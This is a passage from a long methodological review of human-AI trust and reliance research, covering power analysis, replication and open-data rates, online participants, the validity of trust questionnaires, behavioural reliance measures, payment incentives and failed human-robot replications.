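Planning a sample size by simulation takes more work than using a standard formula, but it accounts for repeated answers and differences between claims. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used this method for *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, a preregistered study of how the detail and confidence of an AI's message affect whether people change their minds. They ran a pilot with 57 people to estimate how much participants and claims differed from one another. They then set the effects they wanted to be able to detect, generated artificial datasets for 100 to 500 participants, and counted how often the planned analysis found those effects. With 300 participants, it found them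 more than 80 per cent of the time. The result depends on the chosen effects being realistic.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* had about 150 participants per condition, 20 more than its power calculation required, to allow for technical problems online. Across four studies, participants assigned more responsibility for a mistake to a person who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another person. The six differences ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The repeated finding strengthens the evidence, and the data and code are public, but the studies were not preregistered.

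Only the two papers with large samples ran all their experiments online. Wu and colleagues' participants read short messages on a screen, and those in the responsibility studies imagined or read about a mistake at a bank. The other three papers each tested 30 or 36 people in a laboratory, where they worked with a robot or had their brain activity recorded.

### Replications and open data

In *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025) audited the studies (N = 550) published over those five years in *Human Factors*, a journal about how people work with machines and automation. Replication was a stated aim in 8.59 per cent of the studies they coded. Of these replications, more than half repeated the original method and added something new, about a quarter were conceptual, and about a fifth were direct.

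The replication rate in *Human Factors* is fairly high. An earlier audit of 891 studies in human-computer interaction found that 3 per cent tried to replicate a previous result, and *Replication Crisis in Human-Centered Security Research* (2026) reports only a few published replications in human-centered security. But about three-quarters of the replications in *Human Factors* shared at least one author with the original study, so replications by independent teams make up only about 2 per cent of the journal's studies. A team that repeats its own work can reveal a fluke, but it may carry over an unnoticed quirk of its equipment or instructions.

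In *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025) checked articles in the same journal for explanations of the sample size, preregistration, and shared data, code and materials. Most articles mentioned none of these.

In *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues (2023) scored 118 CHI papers from 2017 and 127 from 2022 on 45 criteria. The newer papers did better on 18 criteria and no better on the other 27. Ten of those 18 were among the 17 transparency criteria. The share of papers that published their interview questions rose from 2 to 25 per cent, one of the larger changes, which Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*.

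Preregistration remained rare. A review that Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite found 32 preregistered papers at CHI from 2018 to 2021. The conference published about 750 papers a year around that time, so roughly 1 per cent of all papers were preregistered, or 2 to 3 per cent of those with statistical tests.

Human-computer interaction journals did little to encourage open research practices. In *Are You Open?*, Ballou, Warriar and Deterding (2021) scored their guidelines on a 29-point scale of openness. The most common score was 0, and the highest was 15. As of 2023, more than 300 journals across the sciences accepted registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's method before the researchers collect data. According to Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues, none of them was in human-computer interaction.

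### Collins's charge

The harshest recent judgement of this research is Jason Collins's *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025). Collins has written about human-AI decisions for close to a decade and has lately worked on using AI to improve financial decisions. After reading hundreds of experiments, Collins concluded that the field operates "as if the replication crisis never happened", with weak theory, small samples, flexible analysis and almost no preregistration. Fewer than 10 per cent of the papers had data in an open repository. Collins also asked many authors for data and materials. About 20 per cent, mostly from economics, management and business schools, sent them within a day. Most of the others never answered.

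This account comes from one experienced reader's personal blog. Collins doesn't list the papers, give a rule for choosing them or provide a tally that someone else could check, so the percentages are best treated as honest estimates from memory. Collins was reading for ideas to use in finance, which may have favoured some kinds of experiment over others.

Audits and surveys support some of the charges. Around 1 per cent of CHI papers are preregistered, which is close to "negligible". Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues also cite research in which few authors who had promised data on request supplied them.

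In a survey of people who published at CHI in 2018 and 2019, about 40 per cent reported sharing some data and about 21 per cent reported sharing raw data. These figures are much higher than Collins's figure for open data, but they measure something different. The survey relied on authors' own accounts, authors who share data may have been more likely to respond, and "some data" can mean much less than a usable file in a public repository. The true rate for experiments on AI advice could be near 10 per cent or well above it.

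Collins also sees no trend toward improvement, but the CHI audit found one for the conference as a whole from 2017 to 2022. Both could be right if researchers on other topics made most of the progress.

Collins expects practitioners to weed out the field's unreliable findings by dropping whatever fails when they try it on real users. Collins does not expect a wave of failed replications to do this, because many experiments use custom software or a specially trained model that would cost too much to rebuild without the original files. Relying on practitioners may work for features whose success shows up in sales or clicks. It is less convincing for oversight, because a company usually cannot see the errors its reviewers missed, so a warning label that does nothing could stay in place for years.

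### Participants recruited online

Researchers who want large samples usually recruit from online panels such as Prolific, whose members take part in studies for pay. This makes 300 participants affordable, but nobody watches the participants while they complete the study.

Inattention is the familiar danger. If 10 per cent of participants click at random, a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.36. The study can make up for this modest loss by recruiting about 120 people per group instead of 100.

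Careless participants are a worse problem in studies of reliance, where they may accept whatever the AI recommends instead of clicking at random, because that is the quickest way through many of these tasks. Suppose attentive participants accept wrong advice 30 per cent of the time, and one participant in ten accepts everything to finish sooner. Measured over-reliance will then be 37 per cent, and a larger sample will not correct it.

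Removing careless participants may make human oversight look better than it is, because some employees who review AI output all day are also bored and in a hurry.

Exclusion rules also matter. Wu and colleagues recruited 320 people and removed 16. Six had failed an attention check, a trial in which the AI's message told them which answer to select. The other ten had answered fewer than half of the fact-checking questions correctly. The AI's answers to those questions were always correct, so this rule may also have removed people who paid attention but distrusted the AI.

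Mitrevska and colleagues used an online study of 178 people to choose the faces they would use as stimuli. They excluded the nine people whose typical response times were in the fastest 5 per cent of the group. This rule removes about 5 per cent of any sample, however careful its members are, so the number of exclusions cannot be used to judge the quality of the panel.

Participants can now also hand the task to a chatbot. Attention checks offer little protection, since a language model can read an instruction to select a particular answer and follow it. The damage depends on the design:

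- In a comparison of people with and without AI, secret use contaminates the group without it. If that group would get 60 per cent right alone and 80 per cent with AI, and one person in five uses AI anyway, the group scores 64 per cent and the measured benefit falls from 20 points to 16.
- In a design with an answer before and after advice, the first answer no longer shows what the person thought. If it came from the same model as the advice, the two will mostly agree, and the researchers will have few disagreements to study.
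- In a test of whether people notice planted errors, a participant's chatbot may find the error, and the researchers will credit the participant with the vigilance.

Some people who oversee AI at work will also consult a second AI system, so this behaviour is worth studying, but researchers have to know when it is happening. They cannot tell how often it happens from exclusion counts like those of Wu and Mitrevska, because the checks used to exclude participants are designed to detect carelessness. Tests of what people can do unaided are safer to run in a laboratory, where an experimenter can see the screen.

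Even attentive panel members may be an unusual group. In Wu and colleagues' final sample, 85 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree and 94 per cent reported moderate or high trust in AI. Campus samples are no more typical. All 36 of Moore and colleagues' participants gave their computer experience the maximum score. An experiment on people who already trust AI may not show how wary people behave, and wary people may need different help.

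### Simulated participants

Researchers can also openly use a language model in place of a human participant. They describe a person to the model, give it the study's materials and record its answers as data. Liu and colleagues built a tool that reads a published paper and its supplementary files, recreates the procedure as a program, and runs it on these "silicon participants".

Twelve social scientists each tried the tool on a study they knew well, and all of them got it to run. The tool flagged 98 places, about eight per study, where information was missing, unclear or contradictory. Some of these flags may be misreadings by the tool, but the number fits Collins's complaint that published descriptions rarely contain enough detail to rebuild an experiment.

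The researchers thought simulated runs were most useful for preparing a study. A simulated run can reveal a confusing instruction, a condition that never appears or an analysis script that crashes before the team pays any participants. It can also help a team understand someone else's procedure before repeating it. This helps small laboratories save participants they could otherwise lose to a broken pilot.

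Liu and colleagues state that their simulations do not replace human evidence for claims about people, and the 12 researchers agreed. A model's answers change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and how the researcher describes the imaginary person. A team can simulate 10,000 participants overnight and get a tiny p-value, but it is evidence only about how the model behaves under one set of prompts. For the same reason, a simulated effect size is a poor basis for a power calculation unless someone has shown that it matches human data on a similar task.

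Language models are an especially poor substitute for human participants in research on trust in AI, which tests whether people notice when a language model is wrong. A simulated participant may make the same mistakes as the model giving advice, or catch errors that a tired person would miss, and researchers can only find out which by running an experiment with people.

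## Whether trust questionnaires measure trust

A large sample does not make up for a questionnaire that measures something other than trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire. Scores on the most popular questionnaire differ clearly between systems that work and systems that fail badly. But they predict only weakly who will follow a system's advice, and researchers disagree about whether the questionnaire should produce one score or two.

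### How researchers validate a questionnaire

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they ask people several related questions, called items, and average the answers. To validate such a questionnaire, they collect evidence that the average reflects trust and not something else, such as liking or a good mood.

They usually start with reliability, the consistency of the scores. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, describe several kinds. A person might take the same test twice, for example, or take two versions of it. Most researchers check only internal consistency, which is whether items on the same topic get similar answers, and report it as Cronbach's alpha. For k equally variable items with an average correlation of r,

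alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between items averages 0.5, a twelve-item scale has an alpha of 0.92 and a three-item scale has an alpha of 0.75. Razin and Feigh want an established scale to have an alpha of at least 0.8. They also set a ceiling of 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high alpha suggests that the items repeat one another.

A questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items measure more than one thing. If seven items correlate at 0.7 with one another, five other items do the same, and the two groups are uncorrelated, alpha for all twelve is still 0.85.

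Factor analysis can detect such groups by finding items whose answers rise and fall together. It attributes each group to an underlying factor. An exploratory analysis estimates the number of factors from the data, while a confirmatory analysis tests a structure chosen in advance. Researchers judge a confirmatory model by its fit statistics. The CFI compares the model with one in which all items are unrelated, and should be at least 0.95. The RMSEA measures how poorly the model fits the data, adjusted for the model's complexity, and should be below 0.06.

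The remaining checks compare scores with something outside the questionnaire:

- Convergent validity: scores correlate with other measures of trust.
- Discriminant validity: scores correlate little with measures of other things, such as how tiring the task was.
- Criterion validity: scores predict an outcome that trust should influence, such as following advice.
- Sensitivity: scores change when the system becomes better or worse.

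### What noise in the ratings does to an effect

Reliability can also be read as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest is noise, which widens the spread of scores without moving the group averages apart. Cohen's d divides the difference between averages by that spread, so noise makes it smaller:

observed d = true d × √reliability

The table applies this to a true effect of 0.4, using the power formula given earlier.

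| Reliability | Observed d | People per group for 80% power | Power with 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 98 | 80% |
| 0.94 | 0.39 | 104 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 140 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 196 | 51% |

A team that replaces a good questionnaire with one hastily written question could need twice as many participants. Noise in either measure also weakens the observed correlation between them, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.3.

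This kind of noise only hides effects, but a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing can produce large effects unrelated to trust.

### How the Trust in Automation Scale came about

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust in Automation Scale in 2000. Other papers call it the Trust between People and Automation scale or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. According to the US Army Research Laboratory report *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), the scale's developers collected words that describe trust and distrust, then asked participants to rate how closely each word related to either idea. Words rated close to trust were rated far from distrust, so the developers concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension.

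They grouped the words and derived 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into one score.

The developers' evidence concerned the meanings of words. Words with opposite meanings can both apply to the same thing, as when a house is too hot in one room and too cold in another. Ratings of actual systems are needed to find out whether people who see more deception in a particular system also have less confidence in it. According to Wright and colleagues, the developers also did not test convergent or discriminant validity. Their scale nevertheless had more than 1,400 citations by 2024.

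### One score or two

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss were the first to test the scale's structure, in 2008. They had 60 students monitor a display with an automated aid and fill in the scale after each of three trials. A model with two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted better than a one-factor model.

Wright and colleagues found the same two factors in 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with autonomous agents in six Army experiments. They had discarded questionnaires that gave the same answer to most of the trust and distrust items. Discarding these should, if anything, have made trust and distrust look more like opposites, so it cannot explain the second factor.

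Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test, a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and rated the AI after each. One system worked properly and the other failed. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

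The single-factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.887 and an RMSEA of 0.157. Two factors fitted better once Scharowski and colleagues had removed item 4 ("I am wary of the AI"), which was equally related to both factors, and item 12 ("I am familiar with the AI"), which was only weakly related to either. The CFI was then 0.961, but the RMSEA was still 0.110, and the model fitted adequately in only one of the four scenarios. They strongly advise against using a single score. The later published version of the study, *To trust or distrust AI*, also supports the two-factor model.

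*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and two universities, also found two factors but drew a different practical conclusion. In a sample of 270 people, a two-factor model with all 12 items had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09. The researchers kept the single average and judged the scale valid for AI, partly because its alpha of 0.94 suggested that the items measured something similar. That argument is weak because alpha can also be high when a scale combines two unrelated groups of items. The researchers also compared two versions of the two-factor model but tested neither against a single-factor model.

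| Study | Data | Structure supported | Treatment of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Bustamante and Bliss | 60 people, three ratings each | Two factors | Kept all 12 |
| Wright and colleagues | 91 people, 503 questionnaires | Two factors | Kept all 12, but questioned item 12 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 people, two ratings each | Two factors, imperfect fit | Dropped items 4 and 12 |
| *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* | 270 people | Two factors, imperfect fit | Kept all 12 in one score |

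Results from a translated version are similar. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* tested samples of 310 and 508 Chinese adults and found that a two-factor model with all 12 items fitted best.

The agreement on two factors does not show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. On this scale, every distrust item is worded negatively and every trust item positively. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so they will rate both "deceptive" and "reliable" highly. This weakens the negative correlation between the two sets of items and can by itself create a second factor. The CSIRO team acknowledges that the second factor may be an artefact of the reversed items.

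Scharowski and colleagues offer evidence for a real difference between trust and distrust. Trust scores correlated at 0.40 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative feelings, while distrust scores correlated at −0.14 with positive feelings and 0.46 with negative ones. If distrust were the reverse of trust, the correlations should have been equal in size and opposite in sign. But a habit of agreeing with statements would skew the correlations in the same direction, because it pushes up every correlation between unreversed ratings. Researchers would need new items to distinguish the two explanations, such as negatively worded statements about trust and positively worded statements about distrust.

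The choice of score depends on which explanation is right. If the second factor comes from a habit of agreeing, a single average is better, because reversing five items cancels much of its effect. Someone who adds a point to every answer raises a 12-item average by only (7 − 5) / 12, or 0.17 points, but raises separate trust and distrust scores by a full point each. If trust and distrust are different attitudes, a single average hides the difference between a user who suspects a system and one who has no opinion of it yet. This matters for oversight because a suspicious user may check the output while an indifferent one may not.

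Splitting the score also reduces precision. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with a target-recognition agent under four conditions. With a single score, trust was significantly lower when people had to complete the agent's reasoning themselves than when the agent inferred it from their input. With the trust items alone, the same difference fell just short of significance, and distrust hardly changed. With 20 people, neither analysis firmly shows which score is better. Until someone resolves the dispute, researchers can report both versions and publish the individual answers.

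### Positive ratings and agreeable people

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the survey skews answers towards positive ratings. They also counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered.

A bias that raises everyone's score by the same amount cancels out when researchers compare two groups, but it undermines claims about the absolute level of trust. If a company reports that its users averaged 4.8 on the seven-point scale, readers cannot conclude that most users trust the product just because 4.8 is above the midpoint. The bias would also affect comparisons if it pushed many people to the top of the scale, where a better system could not raise their ratings further. That was not a problem in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, where even the chatbot that made no mistakes averaged 4.53 on the trust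 items.

Response bias is harder to handle when it differs between people. Posten (2022) reports in *Who's a yea‐sayer?* that people who habitually trust others also agree more with questionnaire statements on many unrelated topics. A correlation between general trustingness and trust in an AI system may therefore partly reflect a shared habit of agreeing. The risk is greatest when both questionnaires contain mainly positive statements.

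### Does the 2025 validation justify the scale?

The CSIRO team ran four studies in which people read a short story about a fictional AI system and then rated it. In one story, an assistant had helped the reader choose a phone plan. Some participants read that the plan worked well, and others read that it had poor reception and tied them to a six-month contract. Other stories varied the system's honesty, for example by having it hide that its top recommendations were paid advertisements.

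In the first two studies, which had 270 participants each, the scale's scores for good and bad systems differed by between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations. About six people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of two standard deviations. Researchers who use the scale in experiments on robots and AI are often looking for effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, such as the effect of an apology or an explanation. Detecting very large differences does not show that the scale can isolate trust when the differences are subtle.

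Scharowski and colleagues' data are some evidence that the scale measures more than a good mood. Ratings of the working chatbot exceeded ratings of the failing one by about 2.1 standard deviations on the trust items, but by only about 0.3 on a measure of positive feelings. Neither team tested whether the scale can separate trust from liking, and confusing the two is the most obvious worry in research on friendly robots.

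The CSIRO researchers also used trust scores to predict whether people intended to use the system. Together with background characteristics and the version of the story, the scores accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in intentions. But participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" straight after rating their trust in the same fictional system. The item "I can trust the AI assistant" had correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 with intentions, so the two questions may be measuring nearly the same thing. The researchers note that people do not always act on their intentions and call for tests against actual behaviour.

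They then cut the scale to three items on how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, half the participants got the short form and half got the full scale. The short form distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as well, with differences of 2.1 and 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 for the full scale.

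A short questionnaire makes it practical to ask about trust repeatedly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 memory trials with an automated aid and rated their trust on a single sliding scale after every trial. A twelve-item questionnaire after each trial would have required 480 answers per person. Frequent ratings can show trust falling after an error and recovering later, which a single rating at the end would miss.

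The three items have an alpha of 0.97, which requires an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so the short form is close to asking one question three times. It also has no distrust items, so a habit of agreeing that moves the full 12-item average by 0.17 points would move the short form's average by a full point. This is a drawback when comparing different people, but it may be acceptable when tracking one person's confidence in a system over time, because the habit stays roughly constant.

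### New wording and rival scales

Researchers often edit questionnaire items to suit their system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, usually without checking the edited version. A typical edit changes "The system is dependable" to "The artificial intelligence is dependable". Such small changes can matter because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called.

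If both groups in an experiment read the same words, their scores remain comparable. Comparisons between experiments are less safe when their wording differs. Suppose the word "AI" lowers every answer by 0.3 points compared with "system". With a standard deviation of 1.3, which is typical of Scharowski and colleagues' data, people would seem to trust AI 0.23 standard deviations less than older automation, purely because of the wording. Even the validation studies differ, with one using "the AI" and the other using terms such as "the AI assistant". A meta-analysis that pools differences within experiments avoids most of this problem, but one that compares average trust across systems or years does not.

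Many teams write their own questions instead. The CSIRO paper cites a review that counted 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in automation, along with many single questions. Razin and Feigh are fairly optimistic that the better questionnaires capture parts of a common psychological model. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found less overlap in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, which reanalysed earlier experiments that had used both the Trust in Automation Scale and a 2017 scale covering a system's performance, process and purpose. The two scales were only weakly related, so a feature might raise trust scores on one and have no effect on the other.

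Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the trust items of the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust Scale for the AI Context, an eight-item scale from 2023. This would be stronger evidence of convergent validity if the two scales had been developed independently, but the developers of the newer scale based it on existing questionnaires, including the older one. The newer scale did fit a single factor well (CFI = 0.986, RMSEA = 0.073), so it is the better choice for a team that wants one trust score, although it does not measure distrust separately.

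Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database use a 13-point checklist to rate how carefully scales for human-robot interaction were developed. They check, for example, whether the developers defined the concept, tested at least ten people per item and published all their initial items. The database's entry *Trust in Automation (TiA)* covers a 19-item questionnaire that Moritz Körber published in 2019, whose name is easily confused with that of the scale from 2000. Körber's questionnaire scored eight out of 13. He defined trust, explained where the items came from and reported tests of reliability and validity. But the sample was too small for the number of initial items, there was no follow-up test of the factor structure, and two items were added after the analysis was finished.

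The checklist helps researchers choosing a scale see where its developers took shortcuts. A high score would show that the developers followed and reported good procedures, which makes the scale more likely to be valid but does not prove that it is.

### Measuring reliance by what people do

Researchers studying oversight can record behaviour instead of asking about attitudes, but they have no agreed measure of reliance either. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) says researchers are torn between theoretical definitions and common practice. Each of the four common measures also captures something other than reliance.

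The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It includes every case where the person would have chosen the same answer alone. On a two-choice task, if a person is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 62 per cent of cases even if the AI has no influence on the person. Agreement also rises when the AI's answer is preselected on the screen. Posten found that habitually trusting people were more likely to stay with a suggested default, so some of that agreement may have little to do with the AI.

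Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring switching. In the two-answer design, they count how often people who first disagreed with the AI adopted its answer. This measure excludes people who already agreed, because they have no chance to switch. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on health advice and could use only 146 of the 385 participants for this measure.

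People who initially disagree with a fairly accurate AI are more likely than other participants to be wrong or unsure, so a switch may reflect doubt about their own answer more than trust in the AI. Some people would also change their answer on a second look without any advice, and a control group that answers twice without AI shows how many. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output may also make people less willing to switch than they would be at work, where they often see the output first.

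For numerical estimates, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a person first estimates 100, sees the AI's estimate of 140 and settles on 120, the weight is 0.5. The measure becomes unstable when the two estimates start close together. With the same AI estimate, a small change from 138 to 141 gives a weight of 1.5. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the people copy the AI and half ignore it has the same average weight as a group in which everyone settles halfway.

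Whether a weight of 0.5 on the AI's advice is too low or too high depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. If their errors are independent and typically the same size, the best weight is 0.5. If their errors are independent but the AI's are typically half as large, the best weight is 0.8. Researchers who call a weight of 0.5 algorithm aversion are therefore assuming that they know how accurate both are.

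None of these three measures separates good advice from bad. For human oversight, the most informative approach is to report two rates: how often people who were wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right adopt incorrect advice. Consider two reviewers on a two-choice task, and only the cases in which they initially disagree with the AI. Reviewer A adopts 80 per cent of correct advice and 40 per cent of incorrect advice. Reviewer B is more cautious and adopts 50 and 10 per cent. Their accuracy on these cases depends on how often the AI is the one that is right:

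| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Accuracy of reviewer A | Accuracy of reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 54% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 64% | 82% |

Neither reviewer is better in general. An experiment in which the AI errs half the time could favour cautious reviewers, who would do worse with the more accurate system a company deploys. Researchers should therefore report both rates and the AI's accuracy, so that readers can recalculate the result for their own setting.

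Estimating two rates also takes more data than estimating one. If the AI makes errors in three of 30 cases and participants are right 70 per cent of the time on their own, researchers get only about two chances per participant to see someone abandon a correct answer. Adding more AI errors would create more chances, but it would make the system less realistic and might teach participants to distrust it.

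### How closely stated trust tracks reliance

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence (their term for reliance) on it. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

In a recent experiment by Kopka and colleagues, participants in the United Kingdom read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then received AI-generated advice, chose again and completed several questionnaires. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice, adopting that advice correlated at 0.24 with scores on the Trust in Automation Scale (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.39), which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour.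 The correlation with a general questionnaire about willingness to trust technology was weaker, at 0.07.

Kopka and colleagues also wrote a new scale about the specific advice, with items such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". Its trust items correlated with behaviour at 0.35, accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation. They argue that older questionnaires mostly measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning beliefs about the system, while theirs measures a person's own attitude towards relying on it.

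The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the new scale's advantage is weak. If the two scales were as closely related in this subgroup as in the whole sample, a standard test of the difference between 0.24 and 0.35 gives a p-value of about 0.09. Participants also answered the new items, which are directly about following advice, after deciding whether to follow it. Someone who had just taken the advice might report feeling comfortable with it to be consistent.

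Trust may be more closely related to behaviour than the low correlations suggest. Kopka and colleagues recorded one decision per person, and a single yes-or-no choice is a noisy measure of a person's general tendency to rely on AI. If that measure had a reliability of 0.3 and the trust scale had a reliability of 0.94, an observed correlation of 0.24 would imply a true correlation of about 0.45. Studies with many decisions per person can estimate the relationship better. Even if the correlation were 0.45, most of the variation in reliance would have other causes, such as workload, time pressure, confidence in one's own answer and whether the person has any real alternative to using the system.

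Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that made automation more or less reliable. Greater reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. A designer who compares two systems by questionnaire can therefore correctly predict which one people will depend on more, but overestimate the difference. This is compatible with the low correlation across people, because a more reliable system may raise everyone's trust and reliance even if the most trusting people are not the ones who rely on it most. An organisation can be much less confident when it uses trust scores to pick out the reviewers most likely to miss errors than when it uses them to compare average attitudes to two interfaces.

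### What participants are paid for

Behaviour in an experiment also depends on the rewards. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 papers that broke down the payment, 47 combined base pay with a bonus, and most of the rest paid only a fixed amount. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount, and few discussed how it might have affected their results.

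A participant who accepts every AI recommendation may be making a sensible economic decision, in which case researchers would be wrong to record it as automation bias. One study in the review paid $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. Suppose a bonus of that size covers 20 decisions, so each correct answer earns five cents. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and careful checking would raise the participant's accuracy to 90 per cent, checking earns an extra half a cent per decision on average. For someone who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, that pays for one and a half seconds of work, and under a fixed payment checking earns nothing extra.

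Larger bonuses make checking more worthwhile, but the rule for earning them also matters. A bonus for overall accuracy encourages people to follow an AI that is usually right, while a bonus for each error they catch encourages suspicion and may lead them to reject good advice. A hospital or bank might consider one missed error far worse than several unnecessary checks, and an experiment that pays the same for every correct answer does not reproduce that priority.

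Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers choose incentives to match the behaviour they want to study, then publish the scheme and the reasons for it. They provide a reporting template and a shared repository. Some participants will work carefully out of interest or conscientiousness whatever the payment, so researchers cannot use the calculation to predict how much a given bonus will change reliance. They can measure this by randomly assigning participants to different payment schemes while keeping the AI and the task the same.

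## Repetitions of human-robot experiments

Researchers have repeated very few human-robot experiments. Ullman, Aladia and Malle (2021) ran the most thorough test of a trust finding. They doubted one of their own studies because it had only 42 participants, so they ran three larger versions of it, and most of the original results did not replicate.

### A trust finding that did not last

In the original study, the team tested whether people trust a robot more when they are "in the loop", and found a statistically significant effect. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) explains "in the loop" as being involved in the robot's actions. If the effect were real, it would complicate human oversight, because giving a supervisor a part in running a system might keep them alert but might also raise their trust and make them less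 inclined to check.

The first follow-up study was a conceptual replication with another robot and 140 people. The second was a direct replication with the original robot and 200 people, and the third was an online comparison with 396. According to *Crisis Ahead?*, the team based these larger samples on power analyses, and all three studies failed to replicate most of the original results. The team concluded that its original main finding must have been a false positive.

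A rough calculation mostly supports that conclusion. Suppose each study compared two equal groups. With 42 people, a difference had to exceed about 0.62 standard deviations to be significant, so the original estimate was at least that large. The smallest of the three replications had about a 96 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the other two were almost certain to detect it. Even if the true effect were only 0.4 standard deviations, the chance of all three missing it would be less than 1 in 500.

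A true effect of 0.2 is harder to exclude, since all three studies would miss it about one time in four. Calling the original result a false positive therefore slightly overstates what three non-significant results can show. Pooling the 736 participants would give about 77 per cent power for an effect of 0.2, provided the effect was the same with both robots and online.

The original team ran the replications and used the same robot in one of them, which weakens the common objection that a replication failed because new researchers used the wrong robot or misunderstood the procedure. The team also had a motive to confirm its own work, but published the opposite result. However, Ullman and colleagues picked this study because they already doubted it, so its failure to replicate does not indicate how a typical trust finding would fare.

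### An audience effect that never reached the robots

Many robot experiments test whether a robot can produce an effect known from human psychology. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, tried this with social facilitation, the effect of a silent observer on a person's performance. In theory, an audience makes people faster at easy, well-practised tasks and worse at difficult ones. The researchers wanted to compare two commercial robots of different sizes, NAO and Pepper, as observers. Before using either, they checked whether a human observer would produce the effect.

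The researchers recruited 45 people on a university campus. Twenty-five worked alone, and 20 worked with a stranger sitting in the room. On a tablet, participants matched coloured shapes for up to 200 rounds, and after 75 rounds a button labelled "Give up" appeared. They then listened to a two-minute history of an invented country and answered eight questions about it. The researchers expected the observed participants to match shapes faster, give up less often and remember less of the story. They found no significant difference on any of these measures.

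In a second experiment, the team moved the observer closer and switched the task to mental arithmetic, with 20 pence for each correct sum and some temptation to cheat. The observer again made no detectable difference, so the team never ran the conditions with a robot. Spitale and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a failure to replicate social facilitation "with robots".

The first experiment is weak evidence against social facilitation. With groups of 25 and 20, it had about 25 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and only differences above about 0.6 standard deviations could reach significance. The psychological literature on social facilitation is far larger, and Irfan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 241 studies. They also point out that the literature's founding experiment is doubtful. In 1898, the psychologist Norman Triplett reported that children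 turned a fishing reel faster alongside a rival, but a later reanalysis of his data found no significant difference.

If the team had tested only the robots and found no effect, they might have concluded that people do not experience a robot as an audience. The human baseline showed that their tasks could not detect the effect of a human audience either. An earlier robot study that Irfan and colleagues describe also included a human observer. On three of its four tasks, people scored higher when a human or a robot watched than when they were alone, and their scores did not differ significantly between the two observers. The researchers took this as a sign that people regard robots as social beings, but a non-significant difference does not show that two effects are equal, especially in a small sample.

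### Other failures and successes

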